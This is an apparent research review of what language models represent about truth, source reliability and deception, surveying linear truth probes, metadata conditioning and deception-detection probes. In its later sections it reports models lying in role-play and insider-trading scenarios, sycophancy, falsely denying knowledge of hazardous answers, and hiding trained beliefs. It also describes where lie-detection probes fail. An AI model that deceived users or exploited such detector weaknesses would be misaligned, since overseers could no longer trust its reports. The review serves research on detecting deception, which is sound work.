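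Garg's results on user attributes show why a test of intent needs carefully matched texts. Sarcasm makes this fairly easy, because it often depends on how a remark fits the situation:

| Remark | In heavy rain | In bright sunshine |
|---|---|---|
| "What lovely weather" | Sarcastic | Sincere |
| "What awful weather" | Sincere | Sarcastic |

If the texts include equal numbers of all four combinations of remark and situation, every word appears as often in sarcastic texts as in sincere ones, so a linear classifier that uses word counts would do no better than chance. If a linear probe on the activations succeeds, the network must have combined the remark with the situation, though it might have detected only a mismatch between them. Adding speakers who have not looked outside, and are simply wrong about the weather, would show whether the probe distinguishes sarcasm from a mistake. Researchers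 could then change the activations from "sincere" to "sarcastic" and check whether the listener in the story becomes more likely to laugh than to disagree.

A chatbot's explanation of Rebecca's remark would be weaker evidence about pre-training, because instruction training directly improves such answers. Drożdż and Heilbron's comparison of probabilities avoids this problem and would work here too. A researcher could give a model without instruction training the same remark in two contexts, once as a hint and once as an answer about hobbies, and check whether "So you want a puppy?" is more likely after the hint.

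## What models encode about truth and the reliability of a source

Whether a statement is true, whether its writer is usually right, and whether people widely assert it are three properties that are easy to confuse. For example, people still say that lightning never strikes the same place twice, although it hits some tall buildings many times a year. Someone who repeats the saying may be right about nearly everything else. Representing each property can lower a language model's loss, but in different parts of the text.

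Knowing what people commonly claim helps a model predict the next word. After "Lightning never strikes the same place", the next word is nearly always "twice", whether or not the saying is true. Knowing whether the writer is reliable helps with the writer's other statements, since someone who believes the saying may be more likely to believe that shaving makes hair grow back thicker. In the earlier worked example, this saved an average of 0.024 bits after one statement. Knowing the truth helps only where the facts affect the text other than through the writer's beliefs, as in the doctors' case notes.

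For most simple facts, the three properties occur together. People widely assert that Paris is the capital of France because it is true, and anyone who seriously denies it is probably wrong about other things too. A probe that separates true sentences from false ones may therefore be detecting any of the three.

### A small world where tracking truth pays

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, looked for the simplest conditions under which tracking truth helps a network predict text. They start from the "truth co-occurrence hypothesis" that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. If this holds, a model that recognises one false statement can predict better by assigning more probability to further false ones.

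Each artificial text has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute. One text might represent "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". Each subject has one correct attribute. With probability $\rho$, both attributes in a text are correct. Otherwise, the program that generates the text picks both at random. The tokens are arbitrary symbols, so true and false texts don't differ in style.

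Suppose there are so many attributes that a random one is almost never correct. A network that has memorised the correct attributes can then tell from the first pair whether the text is true. If it is, the network can predict the last token with certainty, for a loss of zero. A predictor that ignores the first pair does best to give the correct attribute a probability of $\rho$, so its loss on a true text is $-\log_2 \rho$. On a false text, it has only $1-\rho$ to spread over the other attributes, which costs it an extra $-\log_2(1-\rho)$. On average, tracking truth saves

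$$H(\rho) = -\rho \log_2 \rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

This is the binary entropy of the truth rate. It is 1 bit when half the texts are true and about 0.08 bits when 99% are.

In the main experiment, 99% of the texts were true, and a transformer with one attention layer had to learn 512 facts. It memorised them within about 1,000 batches of 128 texts, but at that point it predicted the correct attribute with near certainty even in false texts. It took about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million texts, before a linear probe could tell true texts from false ones at the second subject, where the network predicts the last token. Around the same time, the network began to give the correct attribute a lower probability in false texts. This order makes sense, because the network can't distinguish false attributes from correct ones until it has learned the correct ones. The separation emerged later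 when false texts were rarer, but it emerged even when only one text in a thousand was false.

Ravfogel and colleagues also worked out how a simplified version of the network does this. Its attention layer averages contributions from the subject and the attribute, which cancel if the attribute is correct and otherwise leave a remainder that makes the vector longer. Normalisation then rescales every vector to the same length. With all the learned weights set to 1, the squared length at the first attribute is 2 in a true text and 3 in a false one before rescaling. An entry that equals 1 in both cases becomes 0.71 in the true text and 0.58 in the false one, so a probe can separate them with a cut-off. The researchers prove that without normalisation, no linear probe could separate them at this position. At the second subject, the same rescaling makes the network more confident about the last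 token in true texts.

In this simplified version, the separation appeared as a side effect of memorising the facts, even when every training text was true and tracking truth could not lower the loss. But when the network could learn where to direct its attention, it ignored the first pair in all-true data and the separation did not appear.

The correct attribute is also the one that most often follows its subject in the training texts. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that their model equates truth with frequency. The experiment therefore shows how a network can learn to encode agreement with what most of its training texts assert. It cannot show whether a network would encode the truth instead when most of those texts are wrong.

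### From the small world to ordinary text

The saving depends on how strongly false statements cluster in real documents. To measure this clustering, the researchers used articles in which annotators had labelled each mention of an event. They kept the 71,274 mentions labelled certainly true or certainly false, of which 2.09% were false. Two mentions from the same article were both false 0.09% of the time, about twice the 0.044% expected by chance.

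Doubling the chance rate helps a predictor very little, because false mentions are rare. After one false mention, the probability that another is false rises only from 2.1% to 4.3%. Assuming that both members of a pair have the same overall false rate, the published figures imply a mutual information of about 0.0003 bits per pair. If the two labels always matched, as they do in the four-token texts, it would be 0.15 bits, about 500 times as much. An average article has about 24 of these mentions. Even if every earlier mention helped as much as the first, together they would reduce the uncertainty about the last label by less than 0.01 bits.

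The labels record whether an article says an event happened, not whether the article is correct. Li, Peng and colleagues (2024), who introduced the dataset in *MAVEN-FACT*, told annotators to judge each event from the text alone. "Certainly false" therefore marks an event that the article says did not happen. A planned attack gets this label if an article accurately reports that it never took place, while an invented attack that an article presents as real is labeled "certainly true". The clustering shows that articles that say one event didn't happen tend to say the same of others. These data are not evidence that a website that publishes one false health claim will publish more, although it probably will.

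Tests on larger models give the hypothesis better support. Ravfogel and colleagues had Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, complete a sentence about which language someone speaks. The model gave the correct answer a probability 4.55 times lower after two false sentences of the same kind than after two true ones. It may have inferred that the text was unreliable, or copied the narrower pattern of naming the wrong language in each sentence. Starting with false sentences about chemistry instead would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

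A linear classifier using activations from the model's middle and late layers distinguished true sentences from false ones with over 95% accuracy. Steering the model with the difference between its average activations for true and false sentences tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences. This difference in activations therefore affects the model's predictions.

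They also followed Pythia-6.9B through its training on ordinary text. At each stage, they gave it four factual statements with either true or false context before the last one. The entropy gap in the table is how much more uncertain the model was after false context than after true context.

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | AUROC of a probe for true or false context | Entropy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
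| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 | 0.52 |

The truth signal appears only once the model starts to know facts, as the theory predicts, but the signal and the knowledge then grow together rather than in separate phases. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest this happens because a real model's training keeps introducing new facts. They found no evidence that normalisation creates the separation between true and false statements in Pythia, where the signal builds up gradually over many layers. Their mechanism is therefore one way a network can learn to track truth, but probably not the way Pythia does.

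### Personas and the style of truthful text

*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) offers an older explanation, based on similarities between reliable writers. The BBC and the New York Times, for instance, share a formal style and agree on most facts. The paper proposes that a model can group such writers into a truthful "persona", infer from the context whether the current writer belongs to it, and continue the text accordingly. On this account, a model can predict that a writer's statements will be true before it has checked any of them.

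The main evidence came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that Lin, Hilton and Evans released in 2021 to elicit common misconceptions. They found that larger models were generally less truthful, which fits the idea that models that predict text better also repeat what people say more accurately. A follow-up the next year found that the trend reversed in even larger models. Joshi and colleagues also cite work from that period in which asking a model to answer as a professor made it more truthful. Since this prompt changes which writer the model is predicting without adding facts about the question, the model must already have had some of the right answers available.

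Joshi and colleagues tested a linear probe on the activations of Alpaca, an early instruction-trained model. Using activations for the question alone, the probe predicted whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful, with an F1 score of about 65%. Alpaca had not yet begun its answer, so the signal had to come from the question, perhaps from its style or from a false assumption in it. The probe may only have detected topics on which Alpaca does badly, but it beat guessing within five of the six largest question categories.

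They then trained Alpaca on truthful answers to some of the questions and tested it on 164 others that the facts in those answers didn't help with. The share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%, while training on false answers cut it to 10%. Training on ordinary question-answering data did not raise it. The researchers point out that "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, which weakens the result. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthful training raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, while training on false answers lowered it to 31%. So the evidence that a general tendency to state truths carried over to new questions is weaker than it first appears.

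A more controlled experiment used arithmetic. Each operator had a true and a false meaning, so the same symbol might mean addition or subtraction. Named agents wrote the equations. In one version, some agents nearly always used the true meanings and the others nearly always used the false ones. A probe for whether the network was about to answer truthfully then also worked on operators it had not been trained on. It worked less well on new operators when each agent was truthful about a different set of operators, so that there was no group of generally truthful agents.

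Other probes, trained on a network from the version with truthful agents, recovered the true answer at least 92% of the time and the false answer at least 79% of the time, whichever agent was writing. The network seems to have computed both answers and then selected the one that matched the agent. It could do this partly because the agent's name was a token in the text, whereas a real model has to infer who is writing.

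If truth signals come from style, they should work even for claims that match nothing the model has memorised, and they should mark a falsehood in encyclopedic prose as true. If they come from comparing claims with memorised facts, they should work only for facts the model has memorised, but in any style. The four-token texts have no style, so personas inferred from style cannot explain the result there. Comparison with memorised facts does not easily explain the probe on Alpaca, because a question contains no answer to check. A real model could well use both style and memorised facts.

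*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports that, on medical questions, changing the register (the kind of language used to phrase the same content) left the truth direction largely intact. This is some evidence against the idea that truth probes detect only style.

### Learning which sources to trust

A source's statements can also help a model predict other documents during training. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, asked whether a model learns more from sources whose statements have helped in this way.

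They further trained a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on texts that gave famous people random aliases. Some texts were definitions, each made up of a tag, an alias and a name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". Others were questions and answers that used the aliases, such as what xyz did for a living. Each definition had one of two tags, both random strings. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the answers, and those with the second never did.

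In a second round of training, the model saw only new definitions, some with each tag, and no questions about them. It later answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent over 20 runs. It first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters, and it disappeared when the tags had not indicated reliability. The training loss in the second round was practically the same for both kinds of definition, so it would not have revealed that the model was learning more from one kind than the other.

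When the model answered a question about an alias, a linear probe on its activations could not recover which tag the alias's definition had carried, unless the definitions gave the alias before the tag. This suggests that a model can learn more from a reliable source without keeping an accessible record of where each fact came from, though a failed probe can't prove it. If so, reliability would have shaped the model's parameters without being readable from its activations when it uses the fact.

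Krasheninnikov and colleagues have a partial explanation. After the first round, a training step on a definition with the reliable tag changed the model's parameters in a direction closer to the one that would help it answer the related questions. They could not explain why, on one test, the model learned more from definitions with a tag it had never seen than from those with the reliable tag. Given that result, the model may mostly have learned to discount definitions with the unreliable tag.

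### Giving the model the source

Web pages come with a natural tag, their address, which developers normally leave out of the training text. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the website's name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90% of training and left it out for the rest. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched the average test score of an ordinary model trained on 240 billion.

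The model did just as well when a random string replaced each website's name. The string still marked which documents came from the same website, and the model could learn from those documents what kind of website it was. This doesn't show that the model learned how reliable each website is, since short descriptions of a document's topic worked almost as well.

Afterwards, adding an address to a question had an effect much like the professor prompt. On a test of common sense, the model's accuracy was 54.7% without an address, 60.9% with the address of a trivia website and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Neither address contains any answers, so the model must have associated them with different kinds of writing. Addresses that the researchers invented to suit each test raised this model's average score by 0.5 points and an ordinary model's by only 0.1.

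Later studies reached different conclusions about which labels help. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that full URLs sped up training but that quality scores and broad topic categories did not. In *Beyond URLs* (2025), Fan, Hashemi and colleagues found that finer-grained quality scores also helped. When they probed the resulting models for a document's author, topic and quality, the model trained without labels scored lowest on all three.

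So next-token prediction on plain text left information about the source less accessible than it could have been. But the quality scores measured how educational a page was, not whether its claims were true. The probes were small neural networks rather than linear probes, which makes it harder to separate what the model encoded from what the probe computed.

In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) found that labels can also make a model worse at inferring the source. They trained transformers on sentences from 32 artificial grammars, each defined by five choices between two sets of rules. For some models, half of the training texts had labels for one, three or all five choices. The researchers then tested every model by having it complete sentences without labels.

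| Labels seen in training | Next-token loss at position 5 | Grammatical after 5 tokens | After 10 | After 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8867 | 81% | 83% | 82% |
| One | 0.8867 | 80% | 82% | 88% |
| Three | 0.8867 | 7% | 88% | 88% |
| Five | 0.8866 | 0% | 74% | 83% |

The models had nearly identical losses but encoded the source differently. From the first five tokens, linear probes could identify the grammar in the model trained without labels, but they did little better than chance in the models trained with three or five labels. The gap largely closed after 50 to 100 tokens. This fits the results of Fan and colleagues, who probed documents at the hundredth token, when labels no longer seem to make the grammar harder to identify.

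The near-total failure to complete short prompts is hard to reconcile with the equal losses. A sentence's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a model that almost never continues a sentence correctly should normally have a clearly higher loss. The way the researchers generated the continuations may have exaggerated the difference. The probes don't depend on generated text, so they give better evidence that models with the same loss can differ in how easily a hidden source can be read from their activations.

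### Probes for truth and their critics

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find what a model treats as true without telling the probe which statements were true. Their method uses pairs made of a statement $s$ and its negation $\neg s$. It looks for a probe $p$ that makes the following quantity small:

$$\big(p(s) + p(\neg s) - 1\big)^2 + \min\big(p(s),\, p(\neg s)\big)^2$$

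The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small when one of them is close to zero, which rules out a probe that always answers 50%. Since truth has both features, the hope was that the probe would find it.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, showed that many other properties have them too. If a film review is followed by the remark that Alice thinks it is positive, a probe for Alice's opinion gives 1 to "the review is positive" and 0 to "the review is not positive", so both terms are zero whether or not the review is positive. In experiments, the method often found a character's opinion like this, or an irrelevant word that the researchers had added, when these were prominent in the text.

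The objection applies especially to models trained on prediction, because tracking both what Alice thinks and what is true can help them predict text. Labels help a probe distinguish the two only if its training examples include cases where characters are wrong.

Marks and Tegmark (2024), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used simple, unambiguous statements labeled true or false, such as statements about which country a city is in. True and false statements separated along a direction in the models' activations. The difference between the average activations for true and false statements classified them about as well as a trained classifier, and changing the activations along this direction could make a model treat a false statement as true. This intervention shows that the direction affects the output, but not whether it represents truth or what people widely assert, because people agree on most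 statements of this kind.

A truth probe should at least change its classification when "not" is inserted into a statement. Levinstein and Herrmann (2024), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that earlier probes trained on statements without "not" didn't do this reliably. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably found some other property that happened to match truth in the training data.

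### Negation, new subjects and long conversations

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) shows where in a model this failure occurs. Probes trained on simple factual statements were nearly perfect on such statements from the fourth layer onwards. But on negated statements, probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, which means they ranked almost every false statement above every true one. Probes from the middle layers handled negation well.

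An AUROC of 0 is far more informative than one of 0.5, which would mean guessing. A probe that detects only whether a city and a country belong together would produce this pattern, because it would accept "Paris is not in France" and reject "Paris is not in Japan". The early layers therefore seem to encode whether the words match, much like the comparison in the four-token texts, and the middle layers combine this with the "not". So the objection seems to hold for the early layers but not the middle ones. *Truth Is Universal*, a 2024 paper by Bürger and colleagues, had already described a two-dimensional version of the truth direction that handles negation.

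*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that a probe's success on negated statements depends more on the language model than on the type of probe. It tests this by training probes on plain statements about a topic and applying them to the negated versions, in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It counts any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low bar, since a probe at 0.55 would have little practical use.

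Probes can fail when the questions come from a different source, even if the subject stays the same. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, the probes still failed on negation, and they also failed when moved from one collection of medical questions to another, even between two sets of exam questions. Changing the collection hurt their performance more than changing the medical specialty did. The probes were partly detecting something about each collection other than its language or its branch of medicine.

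*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested whether probes transfer between more varied types of truth, using Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on any one of five types worked well on the other four, but they failed on sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear, and on one unusual form of lying. A probe trained on that form of lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five types, which means it usually ranked false statements as more truthful than true ones.

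A single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them. The activations therefore contain at least one direction that works across all these cases, although most probes trained on a single dataset miss it. The combined probe might still fail on a kind of untruth absent from its training data.

The paper also found that probes transferred between sycophancy and the five types of truth much better in models that had only been pre-trained than in post-trained models. Post-training seems to have made the activations for sycophancy less similar to those for other kinds of untruth, so part of the probes' failure to transfer in chatbots comes from post-training rather than next-token prediction.

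In all these tests, whether a given statement is true or false is fixed. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found that information represented as factual along a linear direction at the start of a conversation can be represented as non-factual by the end, and vice versa. The changes mainly affected information relevant to the conversation, while the representations of generic facts mostly stayed the same.

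We would expect this if the direction tracks what the current text treats as true. In a novel where Napoleon is alive in 1850, the next sentence depends on the story's facts rather than the historical ones, so a good predictor has to follow the story. The model may still need the real facts for whatever the story leaves unchanged. The MAVEN-FACT annotators also followed the text, judging events only by what the article said.

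The paper reports that steering along the same direction can have dramatically different effects at different points in a conversation. Because of this shift, a probe fitted on short, isolated statements may also give the wrong reading after a long exchange, even if the model still has the relevant fact.

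## What models encode about deception

Someone who repeats that lightning never strikes the same place twice is usually mistaken, not lying. A probe for truth can't show this difference because it depends on what the speaker intends. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve something. Under this definition, a true but misleading answer can be deceptive, while an actor's false lines are not. Many studies of language models look instead for lies, defined as statements the speaker believes to be false. Lies are easier to test for, but this definition leaves out misleading truths and, read literally, includes the actor's lines.

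### Who is deceiving whom

In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago convinces Othello that his wife is unfaithful. To predict Othello's next line, a model has to take into account what he wrongly believes, and to predict Iago's, it has to take into account what Iago wants. The argument that next-token prediction makes models represent hidden properties therefore applies well to characters who deceive each other. This is an easy case, though, because Iago tells the audience his plans, so they are stated in the text.

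The argument also applies to deceptive writing, such as fake reviews and fraudulent emails. The writer's intent to deceive is a hidden property, and inferring it helps a model predict the next token only where honest and deceptive texts continue differently.

The argument from next-token prediction doesn't directly cover a chatbot that deceives its user, because pre-training involves no user and the loss doesn't depend on whether the model's own statements are honest. It applies only if the model produces its own lies using what it learned about other people's lies. This is plausible, because post-training starts from a network that can already write as a liar would. But it needs separate evidence, such as a probe trained on deceitful characters that also detects the model's own lies.

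### When a lie is worth noticing

A good lie reads like an honest statement until something exposes it. Suppose a model learns from court files that each contain one witness statement, and a fifth of the witnesses lie. Of the liars, 60% name nobody who could confirm their story, compared with 30% of the honest witnesses. Lies and honest statements are otherwise alike. Each file ends with "confirmed" or "refuted", which records what investigators later found.

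| Statement | How often | Chance that it is a lie | Saving on the final word (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names nobody | 0.36 | 0.333 | 0.070 |
| Names somebody | 0.64 | 0.125 | 0.028 |

Using this cue saves an average of 0.043 bits on only one word per file, or about 0.00004 bits per token in a file of 1,000 tokens. A transformer can also defer this computation until the final word, when it can attend to the earlier statement, so a probe on earlier tokens might find nothing.

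If the files don't include the final word, nothing after the statement depends on whether it was a lie, so linking the cue to lying saves no bits. There might be a second cue, such as the phrase "to be honest" near the end of the statement, which 60% of liars and 30% of honest witnesses use. If the two cues are independent among liars and among honest witnesses, noticing the first helps the model predict the second, but this saves only 0.003 bits. The model could get the whole saving by learning that the two cues go together, and nothing in the files would connect either one with lying.

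Even a perfect reader couldn't detect these lies reliably. When one witness in five lies, the best guess from the first cue is always "honest", because even a witness who names nobody is probably honest. This guess is right 80% of the time. If half the statements were lies, the best possible accuracy would be 65%.

Real texts sometimes expose lies. A detective novel may end with a confession, and a newspaper may print a correction. An article about a scam may quote an email that doesn't itself reveal the scam. A model that learns from the article could then recognise similar wording elsewhere.

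### Lies that people write

People are poor judges of whether a statement is a lie, and even professionals often do no better than chance. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 25 years of attempts to detect human lies automatically from their wording. It combines the results of 3,653 classifiers on 97 datasets and estimates an average accuracy of 74.4%, where guessing would score 50%. People who check statements for specific features, such as the kinds of detail they contain, reach about 70%.

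More advanced language models have not raised accuracy much. After adjusting for other differences between the studies, Loconte and colleagues estimate that transformers such as BERT are 3.5 points more accurate than simple statistical classifiers, and that large language models, which researchers mostly just prompted for a verdict, are 1.2 points less accurate than those classifiers. Classifiers that use word frequencies (81.1%) are slightly more accurate than those that use embeddings (79.5%), the vectors that a network computes to represent a text.

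Some of these scores probably overstate how well the classifiers detect lies. A quarter of the reports used a collection of genuine reviews from TripAdvisor and fake ones written by paid online workers. A classifier can do well on it by telling the two groups of writers apart. Accuracy was 4.7 points lower when researchers trained classifiers on one dataset and tested them on another. Only 12% of the reports used statements that the researchers could fully verify.

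Lies are harder to detect when they are surrounded by true statements. *When lies are mostly truthful* (2025) tested classifiers on accounts that mix the two. Accuracy was 55% for a classifier using word counts, 62% for the same type of classifier using embeddings from a GPT model, and 64% for a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama-3. The embedding classifier works much like a probe, so its seven-point lead over the word-count classifier is some evidence that signs of lying are easier to read from the embeddings than from word counts.

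*Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) describes an earlier study in which AI did slightly better than chance on hotel reviews and on people's opinions of their friends, but reached nearly 80% on real trials. However, labels for trial transcripts can come from judges' decisions, so a model may score well by predicting whom the court believed.

The best accuracy so far may differ from the Bayes ceiling, the best accuracy any classifier could reach from the text, because wrong labels distort the scores and a better classifier might find cues that the tested ones missed. The results are also weak evidence of what a model learns from pre-training alone, because fine-tuning supplies labels and prompting tests only the model's answers.

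### Probes for a model's own lies

Researchers can study a model's own lies by setting up the situation and examining the model's activations while it answers. The best-known probe comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues told a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then supplied the same factual statement as its reply in both cases. They trained a linear classifier to tell from the activations which instruction the model had received. They left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the classifier could not rely on whether the statement turned out to be true.

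The probe also worked in quite different situations, with an AUROC above 0.96 on datasets such as one about insider trading. There, the model plays a trading bot that receives an inside tip. If it makes the trade, its manager asks whether it had inside information, giving it a chance to lie.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-alarm rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work in *Did you lie?* and found that the released code set the cut-off using scores for individual tokens instead of whole responses. After they corrected this, the share of deceptive responses caught in a set of role-play scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%. The correction does not affect the AUROC.

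The original researchers noted that the cut-off was unstable, since a small change such as reading a different layer could greatly alter how many lies the probe caught. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) report in *Position* that the researchers also acknowledged that the probe might detect the topic of deception instead of deception itself.

Later tests on other kinds of deception gave much weaker results. Natarajan and colleagues used the same method on Google's Gemma 2 9B and tested the probe on ten datasets, where its average AUROC was 0.689. It scored 0.984 on a game whose prompt includes an instruction to lie, but 0.374 on a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts facts it otherwise states correctly.

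They then trained probes with instructions that described particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing or concealment. Using the best of these probes for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but the researchers chose them after seeing the results. The best single probe for general use averaged 0.721. Probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Honest and deceptive responses are therefore easy to separate within a dataset, but much of what separates them is specific to that dataset.

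*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) contains 72,863 lies and honest responses from four open models, divided into seven datasets. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes trained on pairs of honest and dishonest instructions performed near chance on most of these datasets when the cut-off was set for a 1% false-alarm rate on ordinary instructions.

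In the hardest dataset, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although it has shown elsewhere that it knows. For Llama-3.3-70B, the benchmark's probe had an AUROC of 0.12, so it usually rated the lies as more honest than the honest answers. Nearly all of these lies are denials of knowledge, while most of the honest answers are not. A detector that labeled every denial as honest would have an AUROC of about 0.08.

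### Role-play, obedience and topic

These probes may have learned to detect an instruction to pretend, or the presence of a liar in the text, because of how researchers train them. Gupta and colleagues tested two of the Goldowsky-Dill probes on responses that contain falsehoods but are not meant to deceive. In these responses, the model was being sarcastic, playing a game that allowed only wrong answers, translating a deceptive line, or reciting one as an actor in rehearsal. The probes often marked these responses as deceptive.

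These are false alarms if the aim is to catch a model deceiving its user. But a model that recites a liar's line may well represent that the character is lying, as the argument about prediction would lead us to expect. A probe for the model's own deception has to distinguish it from a character's lying.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tried to separate lying from several things that often accompany it. They had three models answer questions both as an ordinary assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the assistant would normally say. At first, each answer came with the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed by recognising the character's prompt. They then placed both answers after the character's prompt.

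In three further tests, a probe that relied on something other than truth would get the order wrong:

- **Likelihood:** earlier examples in the prompt make the false answer more likely than the true one.
- **Belief:** the model plays someone who privately believes the falsehood, without an instruction to say so.
- **Obedience:** only the false answer follows the instructions. Asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model answers either "(13)" or "[11]".

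The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B. Below 0.5, a probe usually preferred the false answer.

| What the probe was trained on | Own prompt | Character's prompt for both | Likelihood | Belief | Obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
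| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| The same, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Every row except the last shows a probe from earlier work, and all of these probes failed the obedience test. They seem to have learned partly to detect whether the model is doing as it was told. The last row shows von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. Its training data include both right and wrong answers to questions where the model was told to answer wrongly, so obedience no longer coincides with truth.

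The new probe's perfect scores on the three extra tests are therefore unsurprising, and its result with the characters' prompts is better evidence. Other misleading cues probably remain. On Google's Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three extra tests but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt. The new probe is designed to detect falsehoods, so it should flag a flat-earther's claims even when the user has asked for a story about one.

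But an instruction to lie cannot explain all the results. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared lies that Llama-3.1-70B told on instruction with lies it told when a scenario only gave it a reason to. A probe trained on the instructed lies had an AUROC of 0.918 on the spontaneous ones, and a probe trained on the spontaneous lies had an AUROC of 0.999 on the instructed ones. The average directions for the two kinds of lie also overlapped substantially, with a cosine of about 0.5 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones).

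Luikham also tested whether the activations affect the model's output by steering it away from the direction for instructed fabrication. This turned 97% of the model's spontaneous fabrications into honest answers, compared with 35% for random directions. The result is fairly strong evidence that the two kinds of fabrication share a component, but the sample was small because the model rarely fabricated without an instruction. The labels for the spontaneous lies also came from another language model, which agreed with a human rater on 82% to 85% of a test sample.

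### Is the model lying at all?

To test a detector, researchers need to know which responses are lies, and this is hard to establish for models. Smith and colleagues compare models with animals. An opossum deceives predators by instinct when it plays dead, while a poker player bluffs to make an opponent believe something false. A model that learns in training to give wrong answers to any user called Alice may be more like the opossum, giving those answers without aiming to change what Alice believes.

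Role-play creates a similar problem. In one example from the MASK benchmark, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent with a security breach to hide. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro told the president that the site was secure, which the benchmark would count as dishonest. But Gemini also described its posture and the adrenaline in its veins, as if it were writing fiction. When researchers followed MASK prompts by telling Gemini to stop role-playing and describe itself, it nearly always dropped the character.

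A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Alibaba's Qwen, and found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. They conclude that Gemini's claim to be Qwen is better described as a sincere mistake than as a lie. A deception detector that did not flag this claim could be working correctly.

Cooney and colleagues tried to solve the problem by training models to hold a hidden belief and deny it. One version assumed that the user was a woman. It used the feminine form when translating "I was very pleased" into French, but when asked directly, it answered that it had no information about the user's gender. The researchers kept only lies in which the model's written reasoning revealed the belief. They also checked whether the belief affected answers to new questions that did not mention it. It did in 60% of cases for one version of Qwen and 78%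 for another.

On these 13 models, a probe of the Goldowsky-Dill type had a median balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.52, compared with 0.85 on lies induced by prompts. For a probe on the answer to "Did you lie?", the figure fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Both probes still had an AUROC of 0.75, so part of the problem was that their cut-offs didn't suit the new models. Another language model that read the hidden reasoning reached 0.82, but the way the researchers selected the lies favoured it.

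### The same denial, true and false

The cleanest test compares a lie and an honest answer that use the same words. Al Zami and colleagues did this with the sentence "I do not know the answer." In their data for Llama-3.3-70B, this sentence is a lie 78 times and honest 112 times.

Researchers had each model play deceptive and honest characters, and took the difference between its average activations for the two groups. Applying this direction to the model's own lies directly tests whether the model represents them the way it represents a character's. On three of the four models in *Liars' Bench*, the direction ranked lies across the benchmark better than probes trained on a single dataset. But on the identical denials, it did no better than random directions for Llama and Qwen. On lies about knowledge, it seems to respond mainly to how a reply is worded.

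Al Zami and colleagues then looked for a signal of whether a model can answer a question. They used 60 questions that any large model can answer and 60 that nobody can, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. After each question, they supplied the same denial as the model's reply and recorded the activations. The direction between the two groups of activations separated lies from identical honest denials on two models, narrowly on a third, and not on the fourth.

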